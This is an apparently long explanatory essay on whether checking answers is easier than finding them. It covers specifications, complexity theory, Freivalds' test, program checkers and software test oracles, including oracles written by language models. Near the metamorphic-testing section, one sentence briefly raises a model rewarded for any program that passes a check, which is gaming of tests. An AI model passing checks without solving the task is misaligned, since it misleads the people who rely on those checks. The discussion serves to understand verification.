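The customer for the lift knows that it should stop at the floor, but for some problems nobody can state the requirement at the start. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call these "wicked" problems, and contrast them with the "tame" problems of science, mathematics and chess. They argue that nobody can describe a social policy problem definitively or define a fair outcome objectively, and conclude that policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false.

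One of their examples is poverty. If poverty results from a weak economy, the problem is how to create jobs, but if it results from a lack of skills, the problem is how to train people. Planners cannot state the problem fully without deciding what causes it, and by then they have gone a long way towards choosing a solution. Writing a faithful checker would involve the same decisions.

The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon made a similar observation in a 1973 article on what he called ill-structured problems. An architect starting to design a house has no definite criterion for testing a proposed design. The criteria appear as the architect works, remembers further requirements and asks the client about them. But Simon thought that this process divides the work into smaller problems, each structured well enough to solve. On his account, the architect can check parts of a design before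 anyone can state a criterion for the whole house.

Wentworth thinks even everyday choices can be like this. He cannot write a test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

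Lamport tells people who call their requirements too vague to specify that they need to think harder about what the program should do, since it will have to do something in any case. His example from his own work is a tool that lays out formulas and aligns them as the user intended. Nobody can specify precisely what a user intended, so he wrote six rules about alignment. The rules were easy to put into code but not easy to debug, though debugging them was much easier than debugging the program's 850 lines.

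Lamport admits that the resulting tool does not always do the right thing, and says no program can when the right thing is subjective. His rules are a useful guide to building the tool, but if used as a checker they would accept some layouts that users dislike and reject some that users like.

A checker can also cover only the parts of a task that people can state. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne uses the term "partial verification" for verifying only some of a specification. Pavel Panchekha, a researcher who writes formal specifications for web page layout, argues that most programs have many specifications at different levels and that a single one covering everything is unusual. For instance, a rule that no text may overlap is easy to state and check even if people disagree about whether a page looks good, though an ugly page may still pass.

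### How much a specification has to contain

A specification can leave out nearly all knowledge of method. Breunig didn't have to know Rust or Elixir, and seL4's specification didn't have to explain how to choose between waiting programs. A specification can also leave out any choice that the people who set the task are happy to leave to the solver. Where somebody counted both, the specification was shorter than the code, from one-sixth of its size for Symphony to just over half for seL4. These figures may not be typical, because the developers had all chosen to write a specification. A short specification can also still take a great deal of thought.

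The writer of a faithful checker needs two kinds of knowledge. One is what the people who set the task must decide for themselves, such as how to describe 90 minutes. The other is every fact that connects what the checker can examine with what those people want. For sorting numbers there are almost no such facts, because the checker examines the list itself. For the lift there are two measurements, and for the Airbus there is the behaviour of tyres on a wet runway. The further a checker's evidence is from the result people care about, the more expert knowledge of the subject its writer needs.

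For a task such as designing the Airbus's landing logic, that expertise is also much of what the solver needs, so the sceptics are largely right about such tasks. The checker's writer may need even more. A programmer can avoid a risky technique or a poorly understood part of the problem, but a faithful checker must correctly judge whatever anyone submits, including solutions its writer would never have tried.

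## What complexity theory settles and what it assumes

People who say checking is easier than solving often have in mind the widespread belief that P and NP are different. Wentworth thinks this belief supports a much weaker claim than the one they draw from it.

### Problems selected for easy checking

Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check by definition. Wentworth argues that even if P and NP differ, this shows only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, not how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check.

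He gives an example outside NP. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H predicts halting and stopping otherwise. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about it is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

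The acceptable set here is all programs that halt. It can be described in a few words, but nobody can write a faithful checker for it, however much they know.

Christiano replies that the example compares an easy case of solving with the hardest case of checking. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, he can make one twelve inches tall, whereas checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. But he can reject a borderline pile, or a program that may or may not halt, as he would any delegated work he could not judge.

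An engineer could build Christiano's policy into a checker that accepts only programs in which every loop has a repetition limit set before it begins and no function calls itself, directly or through others. Such programs always finish, and a computer can confirm both conditions by reading the text. This checker has no false accepts, but it rejects a great many programs that would halt. It works well for somebody who wants one halting program, but badly for somebody who has to judge programs other people have already written. Wentworth thinks borderline cases are only part of the trouble, since some programs may come from people who want to fool the checker.

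Another reply, from a commenter on Wentworth's argument, is that P and NP classify yes-or-no questions, not particular ways of proving the answers. With one fixed form of proof, producing a proof may well be easier than checking it. But if people can choose the form, checking a proof never has to be harder than finding one. If they have a method that finds a proof whenever one exists, they can choose a form in which the proof is blank and the checker runs the method and accepts if the method finds a proof.

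Prime numbers are an example. Researchers have known since the mid-1970s that a prime number can come with a short proof that it is prime. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), three computer scientists in Kanpur found a quick test for primes in 2002, so a checker can now run the test and doesn't need the proof. Every problem in P is in NP for the same reason. The commenter considers that part trivial. The substantial claim is that some problems have a quick check but no form of proof that is quick to find, and he says only that there are "arguably" many such problems.

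Being free to choose the form of the answer also removes the difficulty with halting. If the solver must supply a program and a number of steps within which it finishes, the checker can run the program for that many steps to see whether it halts. This checker is faithful, but it judges a different kind of answer. The blank-page checker is limited because it never looks at what the solver submitted. It can confirm that a number is prime, but it can't tell a client whether a particular bridge design is sound.

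Researchers are also less sure than they were about how much harder solving is inside NP. A standard test case, 3-SAT, asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a particular value. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that finding a setting that works takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers depend on this hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had refuted it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has announced a refutation too.

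OpenAI checked its proof in Lean. The Lean version gives a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that would still refute the exponential time hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are leading an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. The claimed method is not fast enough to put 3-SAT in P, so P versus NP would remain open. If the proof stands, 3-SAT is easier to solve than most researchers believed, though solving it by any published method is still much harder than checking a solution.

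### A graph made by tossing coins

Halting is an extreme case because no computer can check it in general. Tasks with a finite check can show the same reversal. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of the pairs. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined, and an independent set is a group in which no pair is joined. Suppose the task is to produce a graph on 1,024 vertices with no clique or independent set of size 20.

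A solver can toss a coin for each of the 523,776 pairs and draw a line whenever it lands heads. The chance that this fails is tiny, as a short count shows:

- A group of 20 vertices has 190 pairs. The chance that all 190 tosses land heads is 2⁻¹⁹⁰, and the chance that they all land tails is the same, so the chance that a given group is a clique or an independent set is 2⁻¹⁸⁹, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁷.
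- There are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 vertices from 1,024.
- The chance that at least one group is bad is at most the two figures multiplied together, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is less than one in a thousand trillion.

Paul Erdős used this argument in 1947 to show that most graphs have the property. *Two-Source Dispersers for Polylogarithmic Entropy and Improved Ramsey Graphs* (2015) credits his paper with starting the "probabilistic method", in which mathematicians prove that an object exists by showing that a random choice would probably produce one.

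Confirming the property for a given graph takes much more work. There are too many groups of 20 to check them all, but a better search builds cliques one vertex at a time and abandons a group as soon as it finds a pair with no line. In a coin-flip graph of this size, it would go through roughly 330 billion cliques, and about as many independent sets when it looked for those. A computer can get through that many, so it could settle the question for a single graph.

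The search becomes impractical as graphs grow. For a graph on about a million vertices, the corresponding group size is 40. Making the graph takes about 550 billion coin tosses, which is manageable, but the same search would meet more than 10⁴⁷ cliques. *Some spin glass ideas applied to the clique problem* reports tests on random graphs of 128 to 16,384 vertices. An exhaustive search program certified the size of the largest clique in the smaller graphs but was too slow for the larger ones.

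Nobody knows a fast way to check that an arbitrary graph has no clique or independent set above a certain size, and there is some evidence that none exists. In *The complexity of proving that a graph is Ramsey*, Lauria, Pudlák and colleagues (2013) studied proofs of this property in resolution, a system with a single rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", conclude "A or B". They proved that for every graph with this property, the shortest proof is about as long as a brute-force search, and its length grows faster than any fixed power of the number of vertices. Most programs used for logic problems of this kind in effect search for resolution proofs, so the result rules out a large class of methods as fast checks. Other methods might still be fast, and the result depends on one particular way of writing the question in logic.

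Lauria and colleagues observe that somebody who receives such a graph without a suitable certificate must either verify it again or trust it blindly. The person who tossed the coins has good grounds for confidence because they know how the graph was made, but the recipient cannot tell this from the graph. A dishonest sender could toss the coins, pick 20 vertices and add the missing lines between them, changing only about 95 of the 523,776 pairs. Somebody who knows where to look can easily expose the fraud by naming the 20 vertices and letting others inspect the 190 pairs. Christiano pointed out that security flaws in software are also easy to expose once somebody knows where to look.

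Complexity theorists study a general form of this task, called range avoidance. The solver receives a program that turns short strings of zeros and ones into longer strings, and has to find a long string that the program never produces. Such a string must exist because there are more long strings than short ones. The graph task is an example, because any graph with a clique or an independent set of 20 vertices has a shorter description. The description names the 20 vertices, says which kind of group they form, and records whether each remaining pair is connected. With an efficient code for the 20 vertices, this takes 50 bits fewer than recording every pair. A program that expands these descriptions into graphs produces every bad graph, so any graph it never produces is a correct answer.

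In range avoidance, the task is to find a long string that a given program never outputs from any shorter input. A random guess usually works if the outputs are long enough, but confirming it can mean ruling out every possible input. If the program turns 100 bits into 120, a random 120-bit string is a possible output at most about once in a million times, while confirming the guess could mean checking about 10³⁰ inputs. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) notes that a fast method with no random choices would be a breakthrough in several parts of complexity theory. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) lists many problems of this kind, including finding good error-correcting codes and finding rigid matrices, which matter for proving limits on computation.

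These examples show that checking is not always easier than solving. They are less relevant to ordinary tasks, such as completing a sudoku or designing a bridge, because a random guess is almost never a good answer to those.

### One right answer or many

Such a reversal cannot happen when a task has a single right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why in an appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Anyone with a reliable solver for such a task can check a submitted answer by running the solver and seeing whether the two answers match. Checking is therefore never harder than solving, apart from the small extra work of the comparison. For Wei's 900-digit sum, solving the problem again and comparing answers is about the best a checker can do.

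The method fails when a task has many right answers. If the task is to name a prime number below ten and the solver returns 7, a checker that compares submissions with 7 will wrongly reject 2, 3 and 5. Checking can be much harder than solving only if a task has more than one right answer. The halting-program and coin-flip-graph tasks both have an enormous number.

Chandak and colleagues compare solving to throwing a dart at a board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but someone judging every throw still needs to know exactly where the edge is. They also give a formula for how far a checker can substitute for a solver. Someone who guesses at random and checks each guess will need, on average, as many guesses as the number of possible answers divided by the number of right ones. A four-digit code takes 10,000 guesses on average if only one code works, and four if 2,500 do. For most questions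 with a unique answer of any substantial length, the number of guesses is impractically large, which is why having a checker is not the same as having a solver.

A task can have many right answers and still be easy to check. Chandak and colleagues mention the task of naming an odd number, which has infinitely many right answers, but a checker only has to look at the last digit. The difficulty of checking depends on how complicated the boundary of the acceptable set is. Chandak and colleagues also describe the task of drawing a graph in which the shortest route between two vertices has a given length. Here, checking an answer directly works better than comparing it with a reference solution. A checker can quickly measure the shortest route, but one that compared each submission with a single reference graph would reject nearly every correct answer.

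A task can also have one right answer that people write in several ways, such as "0.5", "one half" and "50 per cent". The checker must then recognise that two expressions mean the same thing. This is usually simple for numbers, but Chandak and colleagues note that it can take great expertise to tell whether two mathematical proofs are equivalent.

### Checking without solving again

A checker that solves the task itself and compares answers saves no computing. Some tasks can be checked with much less work. In *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, Dumas and Kaltofen (2014) consider a customer who pays a cloud company to do a computation and wants to verify the result with less computing than redoing it would take. They build on, among other tools, Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for checking the product of two square matrices (tables of numbers).

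To multiply two tables A and B by the school method, a computer combines every row of A with every column of B. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test checks a claimed product C without computing AB. It picks a random list v of 1,000 zeros and ones and works out Bv, then A(Bv), then Cv. If C is correct, A(Bv) and Cv must be equal. Each of the three steps combines one table with one list, which takes at most a million multiplications, so a round takes at most 3 million. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million, about one-seventeenth of the work of the school method. Faster multiplication methods reduce this advantage somewhat.

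A single round of the test can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose a program returns 51 in place of 50. With v = (1, 0), both sides of the test equal (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With v = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the test catches it. Of the four possible lists, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error.

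If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing the matching entry of v from 0 to 1, with the rest of v fixed, changes the difference between the two sides. The two sides can therefore be equal for at most one of those two values, so a round misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty independent rounds all miss it less than once in a million times. The test never rejects a correct product.

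The matrix test supports the optimists because it takes less computation than known methods of multiplying matrices, and because its writer has to know what a matrix product is but not any clever way to compute one. This advantage doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, since matrix multiplication is already in P.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked for which other functions a program's answers could be checked in this spirit. Their "program checker" is narrower than a checker in the general sense. It judges the answer that a program P gives on one particular input, x, and it may run P on other inputs as well. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, sets out the definition. The checker must run in polynomial time, not counting the time P takes, may make random choices, and must meet two conditions for every program P and input x:

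- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs the correct answer for x with high probability.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker outputs either "fail" or the correct answer with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the definition allows either verdict, since the program does have a bug.

One example is a checker for a program P that decides whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their vertices. If P answers "different", the checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its vertex names, and runs P on the first graph and the shuffled one. If the graphs are different, a correct program will answer "identical" exactly when the shuffled graph came from the first. But if the graphs are identical, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so P gives the expected answer only half the time. Twenty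 rounds reduce the chance of missing the error to about one in a million. If P answers "identical", the checker uses further runs of P to work out which vertex corresponds to which, then checks that the edges match.

Blum and Kannan also found program checkers for sorting and for the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. Later researchers found them for functions that seem far harder to compute, such as the permanent. The permanent of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. For a matrix with 13 rows and columns, it is a sum of more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. It also equals a sum of 13 permanents of smaller matrices, each multiplied by one entry from the top row.

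Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this fact to build a check. If a program's total is wrong, then either its values for the 13 smaller permanents do not add up to that total, which the checker can detect, or at least one of those values is wrong. Checking one of the 13 at random would usually miss a single wrong value, so they combined the 13 smaller tables into one whose entries depend on a number x, in such a way that an error in any of the 13 shows up at nearly every value of x. The checker picks x at random, which leaves one claim about one smaller table, and repeats the process until the table is small enough to calculate its permanent directly.

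In November 2026, according to NDTV, Anthropic released a paper in which its model Claude claims to prove that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a polynomial number of steps. Lean had confirmed the proof, but according to Anthropic's notes, no human mathematician had checked it. If the proof is correct, no quick method of that kind can compute the permanent, but a computer can still check its values with little work of its own, as long as it can keep running the program that produced them.

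That condition matters because repeated runs take time. Dumas and Kaltofen point out that Blum and Kannan's check for matrix rank may take longer than computing the rank. Some problems may not have program checkers at all. Williams says there seems to be none for a version of 3-SAT in which a small circuit encodes a vastly larger set of conditions. Whether ordinary 3-SAT has one is a long-standing open question. If a program says that a solution exists, the checker can make it produce one by fixing the variables one at a time, but it is difficult to check a program's answer that there is no solution.

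### The first answer the checker accepts

The sceptics hold that a faithful checker already contains most of what a solver needs to know. Complexity theory offers a precise version of this idea. If a task has a faithful checker and at least one acceptable answer, then "the first answer, in alphabetical order, that the checker accepts" identifies one solution. Anyone who has the task and the checker therefore has a complete description of that solution, and lacks only the computing power to search for it.

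In a sudoku, the rules and printed clues determine every empty square, so filling them in takes work but adds no information. In the coin-flip task, listing the edges of a graph on 1,024 vertices takes 523,776 bits, yet the phrase "the first such graph with no clique or independent set of 20 vertices" is enough to describe one. Tossing coins produces a suitable graph almost immediately, but almost certainly not the one that phrase describes.

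The same holds for mathematics. Once mathematicians had written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, the phrase "the first proof of this statement that Lean accepts" described a proof, provided one existed. Alpöge's 17 million lines added nothing to the description of the problem, but they supplied the result of a search that nobody could have carried out by trying the possibilities in order.

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that is, in one sense, as good as any other. It runs every possible program at once, giving each program of ℓ bits about 1/2^ℓ of the computer's time. It passes whatever the programs print to the checker and stops at the first answer the checker accepts. If finding an answer with some ℓ-bit program and checking it takes t steps in total, Levin's search will succeed in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps.

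The factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the task. Complexity theorists care about how running time grows, so for them Levin's search is as fast as the best possible method. If P equals NP, it finds answers to every solvable NP problem in polynomial time, even though nobody knows which program produces them. In practice the factor makes the search useless. For a program of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹.

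The guarantee also has conditions. An acceptable answer must exist, or the search never stops. The checker must be quick, because the search runs it on everything any program prints. It must also never accept a wrong answer, since the search stops at the first answer that passes. If Lean had a bug that accepted a short false proof, Levin's search would probably find that proof long before a genuine proof of anything difficult.

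This makes the sceptics partly right. If an engineer has put the behaviour of tyres on a wet runway into a faithful checker for the Airbus's landing logic, a solver can in principle find a correct design by trial and error against the checker, without being taught about aquaplaning. But using the information in a checker may take an astronomical amount of work. A beginner who knows only the rules of sudoku can't yet solve a hard puzzle quickly. That takes techniques that the rules don't provide, and when checking is easy and solving is hard, those techniques are most of the solver's expertise.

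### A criterion that somebody has already written

Each of these results starts from an exact criterion for a right answer. Chandak and colleagues explicitly assume that somebody can determine whether any response to a question is true, so the set of correct answers is well defined. Freivalds' test relies on the definition of a matrix product, and Levin's search needs a checker before it can begin.

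The assumption leaves out what research on verified computation has shown. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who sends a computation to an untrusted computer and receives the output with a proof that the computer carried it out correctly. In an example the report takes from Quanta magazine, a million computer scientists have dinner and one of them wants to check the bill. Adding it up line by line would take a long time. Two papers in 1992 showed that any such bill can be rewritten so that a few queries are enough to check it, and that the same is true of any computation or mathematical proof. The check is random and has a small chance of accepting a wrong total.

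Checking the addition on a restaurant bill confirms that the restaurant added correctly. It would not reveal a charge for a dish nobody ordered, because the check takes the list of dishes as given. Woodcock and colleagues make the same distinction for software. Verified computation takes the program as given and confirms that another computer ran it properly. To find out whether the program itself is right, somebody has to write a second description of what it should do and compare the program with it.

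Wentworth wanted to choose a refrigerator by his own long-term values, and that task has no such description. A commenter in an online discussion of verification argued that people who bring P versus NP into examples like this are using the word "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory a problem is a precise mathematical question, such as how many ways there are to satisfy a logical formula. That problem is probably outside NP, but anybody can describe a procedure that would solve it given enough time, which is to try every assignment and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe any procedure, however slow, for finding the refrigerator that is best by Wentworth's values. The task is not known to be in NP because nobody has written it as a mathematical question, and a faster computer would not help.

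The commenter then imagines that somebody had written the question as a function that quickly scores how well a refrigerator serves Wentworth's values. The task would then be in P as well as NP. With forty models on sale, a computer would have to score all forty to find the best one, and would have to do the same to confirm somebody else's recommendation. The only hard part would be writing the function, as with the rule for comparing job applicants.

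## Where software tests get their expected answers

Software testers often have no exact criterion for a right answer, a difficulty known as the test oracle problem. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that calculates sines and returns 0.4695 for 28 degrees. Few people could tell whether that is right, because the sine of an angle is usually an endless decimal that nobody knows by heart. A tester could compare the result with another sine program's. But if testing always required a second program that gives the right output, writing a checker would take as much knowledge as solving the task.

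### Programs written to find an unknown answer

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker challenged the belief that a tester can always tell whether a program's output is correct. She called programs for which this fails "non-testable". Course slides from the research group COINSE list three types:

- Somebody wrote the program to find an answer that nobody has, as with most scientific computing.
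- The program produces so much output that checking all of it costs too much.
- The tester misunderstands what the program should do. For example, a tester who believes that 1900 was a leap year would fail a correct calendar.

Programs of the first type support the sceptics most directly. Weyuker observed that nobody would need to write such a program if the correct answer were known. Even so, a tester can reject some answers without knowing the right one. For example, a program that forecasts the population of France for 2050 has a bug if it returns 300 people.

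To describe this kind of partial knowledge, Barr and colleagues imagine a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right verdict, though they say nobody can have one except in trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one. The test on the population forecast is complete but far from sound, because it accepts every plausible wrong figure.

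A survey of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 sorts them by how testers obtain a verdict. The largest group, 317, covers oracles (the means of judging whether a program's output is correct) that somebody specifies, usually in a formal language. In one early system, for example, a rule states that adding an item to a stack and then removing the top item must leave the original stack. The rule has an exception for a full stack, which cannot take another item, and a tester who forgot the exception would fail correct programs.

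Another 245 publications derive the oracle from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program. A further 76 look for obvious faults such as crashes, and the last 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to decide. In those cases researchers try to make the person's work easier. The survey describes a technique by Sheeva Afshan and colleagues that generates test inputs resembling real words instead of random letters, which helped people judge the outputs faster and more accurately.

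### Comparison with an independent program

Weyuker and Martin Davis proposed testing a program against a second one, which they called a pseudo-oracle, written by a different team and perhaps in a different programming language. The tester runs both on the same input and accepts the output if the two outputs match. Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems extend the idea by running several versions at once and using the majority output.

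This method catches mistakes that only one team makes but misses those the teams share, such as misreading the same sentence in the requirements. When the programs disagree, the tester knows to investigate but not which program is wrong. If a task has several right answers, both may be right.

A pseudo-oracle contains a complete second solution, so using one takes as much knowledge as solving the task, unless somebody has already written that solution. Programming contest websites, for example, hold many programs that have passed the official tests. But a single accepted program can mislead, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They asked language models to write tests for contest tasks, then altered the test inputs automatically to produce more tests. For each input, they took the output of one accepted program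 as the expected answer. By this measure, the altered tests appeared to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more of the faulty programs than the original tests, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

Liang and colleagues then ran the same tests on other accepted programs and removed every test on which any of them failed or gave a different output. The improvement fell to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Adding a single accepted program removed most of the false gain.

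Most of the trouble came from inputs that the tasks did not allow. Suppose a task specifies that every list contains at least one number, and an alteration produces an empty list. If the accepted program prints 0 and a faulty one crashes, the test gets credit for finding a fault, even though the task rules out empty lists. Two doctoral students in software engineering examined 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, Liang and colleagues estimate that both students would judge 94 per cent of the disputed inputs invalid and nearly 4 per cent valid.

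The 18 valid inputs in the sample matter because the programs disagreed on cases the task covered. The students' own answers supported the program that had supplied the expected outputs in 13 of them, another accepted program in one, and neither side clearly in the other four. Agreement between accepted programs is therefore good evidence that a test is sound, but not proof.

### Comparison with an earlier version

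Programmers often change software that already works reasonably well. In regression testing, they run the new version on the same inputs as the old one and look for differences. They need to know that the old version was good enough to trust, but not why its outputs were right.

Suppose a programmer rewrites part of a program that calculates postage to make it faster. If a one-kilogram parcel cost 3 pounds before and costs 5 pounds now, the rewrite has probably broken something. But if the old version undercharged for parcels over 20 kilograms, a test that takes its expected answers from that version will accept the same undercharge in the new one and reject a correct charge.

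The old version also can't be used to check a new feature, such as postage to another country, because it has no output to compare. If the post office raises its prices, many of the old answers become wrong. Barr and colleagues treat a change in requirements separately from a new feature because testers have to replace some of the old expected answers, rather than just add new ones.

Programmers can also extract general rules from a program's past behaviour with a tool such as Daikon, which runs the program on many inputs and keeps every candidate rule that no run has broken. If every test parcel cost something to send, Daikon might propose the rule that the charge is always more than zero, which would be wrong if the post office carries mail for blind people free. Somebody who knows about postage has to remove such rules by hand. In a study of Java programs described in the survey, people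 misjudged half of the incorrect rules Daikon proposed.

### Faults that need no expected answer

Crashing, freezing and using more and more memory without releasing it are almost always faults, whatever the program is for. A tester can look for them without a specification or any knowledge of the subject. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program random inputs and records any that make it crash. This is easy to do on a huge scale because "does not crash" applies to every input, so nobody has to work out an expected answer for each one.

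Fuzzing often finds security flaws, and looking for obvious faults can reveal a lot in ordinary software too. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Filippo Ricca and Paolo Tonella in which 60 per cent of the web applications examined had anomalies such as broken navigation. But these tests miss wrong answers that come without an obvious fault, so they would pass the sine routine if it returned 0.9 for 28 degrees. A crash isn't always a fault either, since some programs exist to make other software crash.

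Most tools that write tests automatically rely on trivial oracles, which limits the faults their tests can detect, according to *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020). In its experiments, the tests detected more faults when the researchers added metamorphic relations.

### Relations between answers

A metamorphic relation connects a program's outputs on two or more inputs. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues (2016) describe it as a way of changing the input and a rule for comparing the outputs. They trace metamorphic testing to a 1998 technical report, although programmers had used similar checks on numerical software earlier.

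For the sine routine, one such relation is sin(x) = sin(180° − x). The sines of 29 and 151 degrees must therefore be equal. A tester can run the routine on both angles and compare the results without knowing what either should be. Here is what happens with five routines:

| Routine | Output for 29° | Output for 151° | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sine | 0.4848 | 0.4848 | Pass |
| Formula cut off after three terms | 0.4848 | 0.6441 | Fail |
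| Cosine, used by mistake | 0.8746 | −0.8746 | Fail |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| x(180 − x)/8100, a rough approximation | 0.5406 | 0.5406 | Pass |

The second routine uses x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, the first three terms of a standard formula for the sine, where x is the angle in radians. It is accurate for small angles but not for large ones. A tester who tried only 29 degrees would have missed the fault, even after looking up the right answer.

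The last two routines are false accepts. The tester can describe every false accept of this relation in advance, because a routine passes on all angles exactly when its outputs below 90 degrees mirror those above. This helps in choosing further relations. Adding 360 degrees to an angle doesn't change its sine, but the rough approximation returns about −10 for 389 degrees, so it fails this relation. *PSALM* (2025), a paper about choosing inputs for metamorphic tests, also uses the rule sin(−x) = −sin(x).

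The routine that always returns 0 satisfies all three relations. A fourth, sin²(x) + sin²(90° − x) = 1, rejects it, since 0 + 0 is not 1. But some wrong routines pass all four. One multiplies the angle by five before taking the sine. It gives the right answers for 30 and 90 degrees (0.5 and 1), but for 29 degrees it returns the sine of 145 degrees, about 0.5736 instead of 0.4848.

Few programmers would make that mistake by accident, so a handful of relations may catch most real errors. *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which a small number of varied relations detected about as many faults as a test oracle did. Inexperienced testers could find enough suitable relations after very little training. This strongly supports the optimists when the aim is to find faults in programs that people wrote in good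 faith, but it is weaker evidence about a model rewarded for any program that passes.

Relations also help when nobody could write a complete list of right answers. Nobody can say exactly which pages a search engine should return for "tigers", but a search for "tigers or lions" should never return fewer pages than a search for "tigers" alone. Barr and colleagues describe how Zhi Quan Zhou and others tested Google and Yahoo! with such relations. In *Metamorphic Testing for Cybersecurity*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that the method found previously unknown bugs in code obfuscators, which rewrite programs to make them hard for people to understand.

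*Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report released online in 2020, says that the method still generally requires the tester to know something about the problem domain, though no complicated theory. For example, the tester has to know that sines mirror around 90 degrees, a school-level fact that is much less than a method for calculating them. A wrong relation would make correct programs fail. Barr and colleagues say that people usually find the relations by hand, and in 2015 they considered automating this step the method's biggest challenge.

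### When the checks amount to a solution

A tester could try to go on adding relations until only a correct sine routine would pass. For example, two more facts are enough by themselves:

- sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x)
- For a very small angle, the sine is almost equal to the angle in radians, and the match gets better as the angle shrinks.

Together these facts rule out every wrong routine, including the one that multiplies the angle by five. They also give a way to calculate a sine. To find the sine of 29 degrees, the tester divides the angle by three four times, which gives about 0.358 degrees, or 0.0062487 radians. By the second fact, the tester can use this number as the sine of the small angle. Applying the first fact four times then gives 0.01875, 0.05621, 0.16792 and 0.48481, the sine of 29 degrees to five decimal places.

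A tester who can write a checker that rejects every wrong sine can also write a routine that computes sines. To find a sine to four decimal places, the routine could try all 20,001 candidates between −1 and 1 and return the one the checker accepts. In principle, the same method works for any task with one right answer for each input, because a faithful checker determines that answer, as the rules of a sudoku determine its solution.

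But a faithful checker does not always contain a practical method of solving. A program can check a claimed square root of 2 by squaring it and seeing whether the result is close enough to 2, which takes one multiplication and no knowledge of how to find square roots. The corresponding check for a sine would convert it back into an angle, and that routine is about as hard to write as the sine routine itself. The sceptics are therefore right about functions like the sine, for which the obvious faithful checker is a second solution, but wrong about functions that are easy to reverse, like the square root, and about sorting, where the checker needs only the two conditions on the output.

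A tester needs to know far less to write a partial oracle. Each true statement about the output excludes some wrong programs, and the tester can use it without knowing the full correct output. But passing such a check doesn't show that a program is correct.

### Where language models get the answer

Language models now write many of these tests and need a source for the expected answers. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies of oracles that a model wrote or in which a model acted as the judge. They classified each study by its source of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend the verdict. Their example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, tested on 1900. The right answer is "no", because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

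| Source of authority | What would settle the answer for 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | The rule about dividing by 4, 100 and 400 | 35 |
| The existing code or its tests | Whatever the function returns now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the model learned about leap years in training | 17 |
| People | A reviewer's decision or criteria | 7 |
| A second implementation | The answer from another calendar program | 5 |
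| An earlier version | What the function returned before the last change | 2 |
| Obvious faults | Whether the function crashes | 0 |

The last row is empty partly because Mughal and Bilal left out studies that relied on crashes alone, since detecting a crash doesn't require a language model. Four of the 83 studies used crashes or similar signals in a supporting role.

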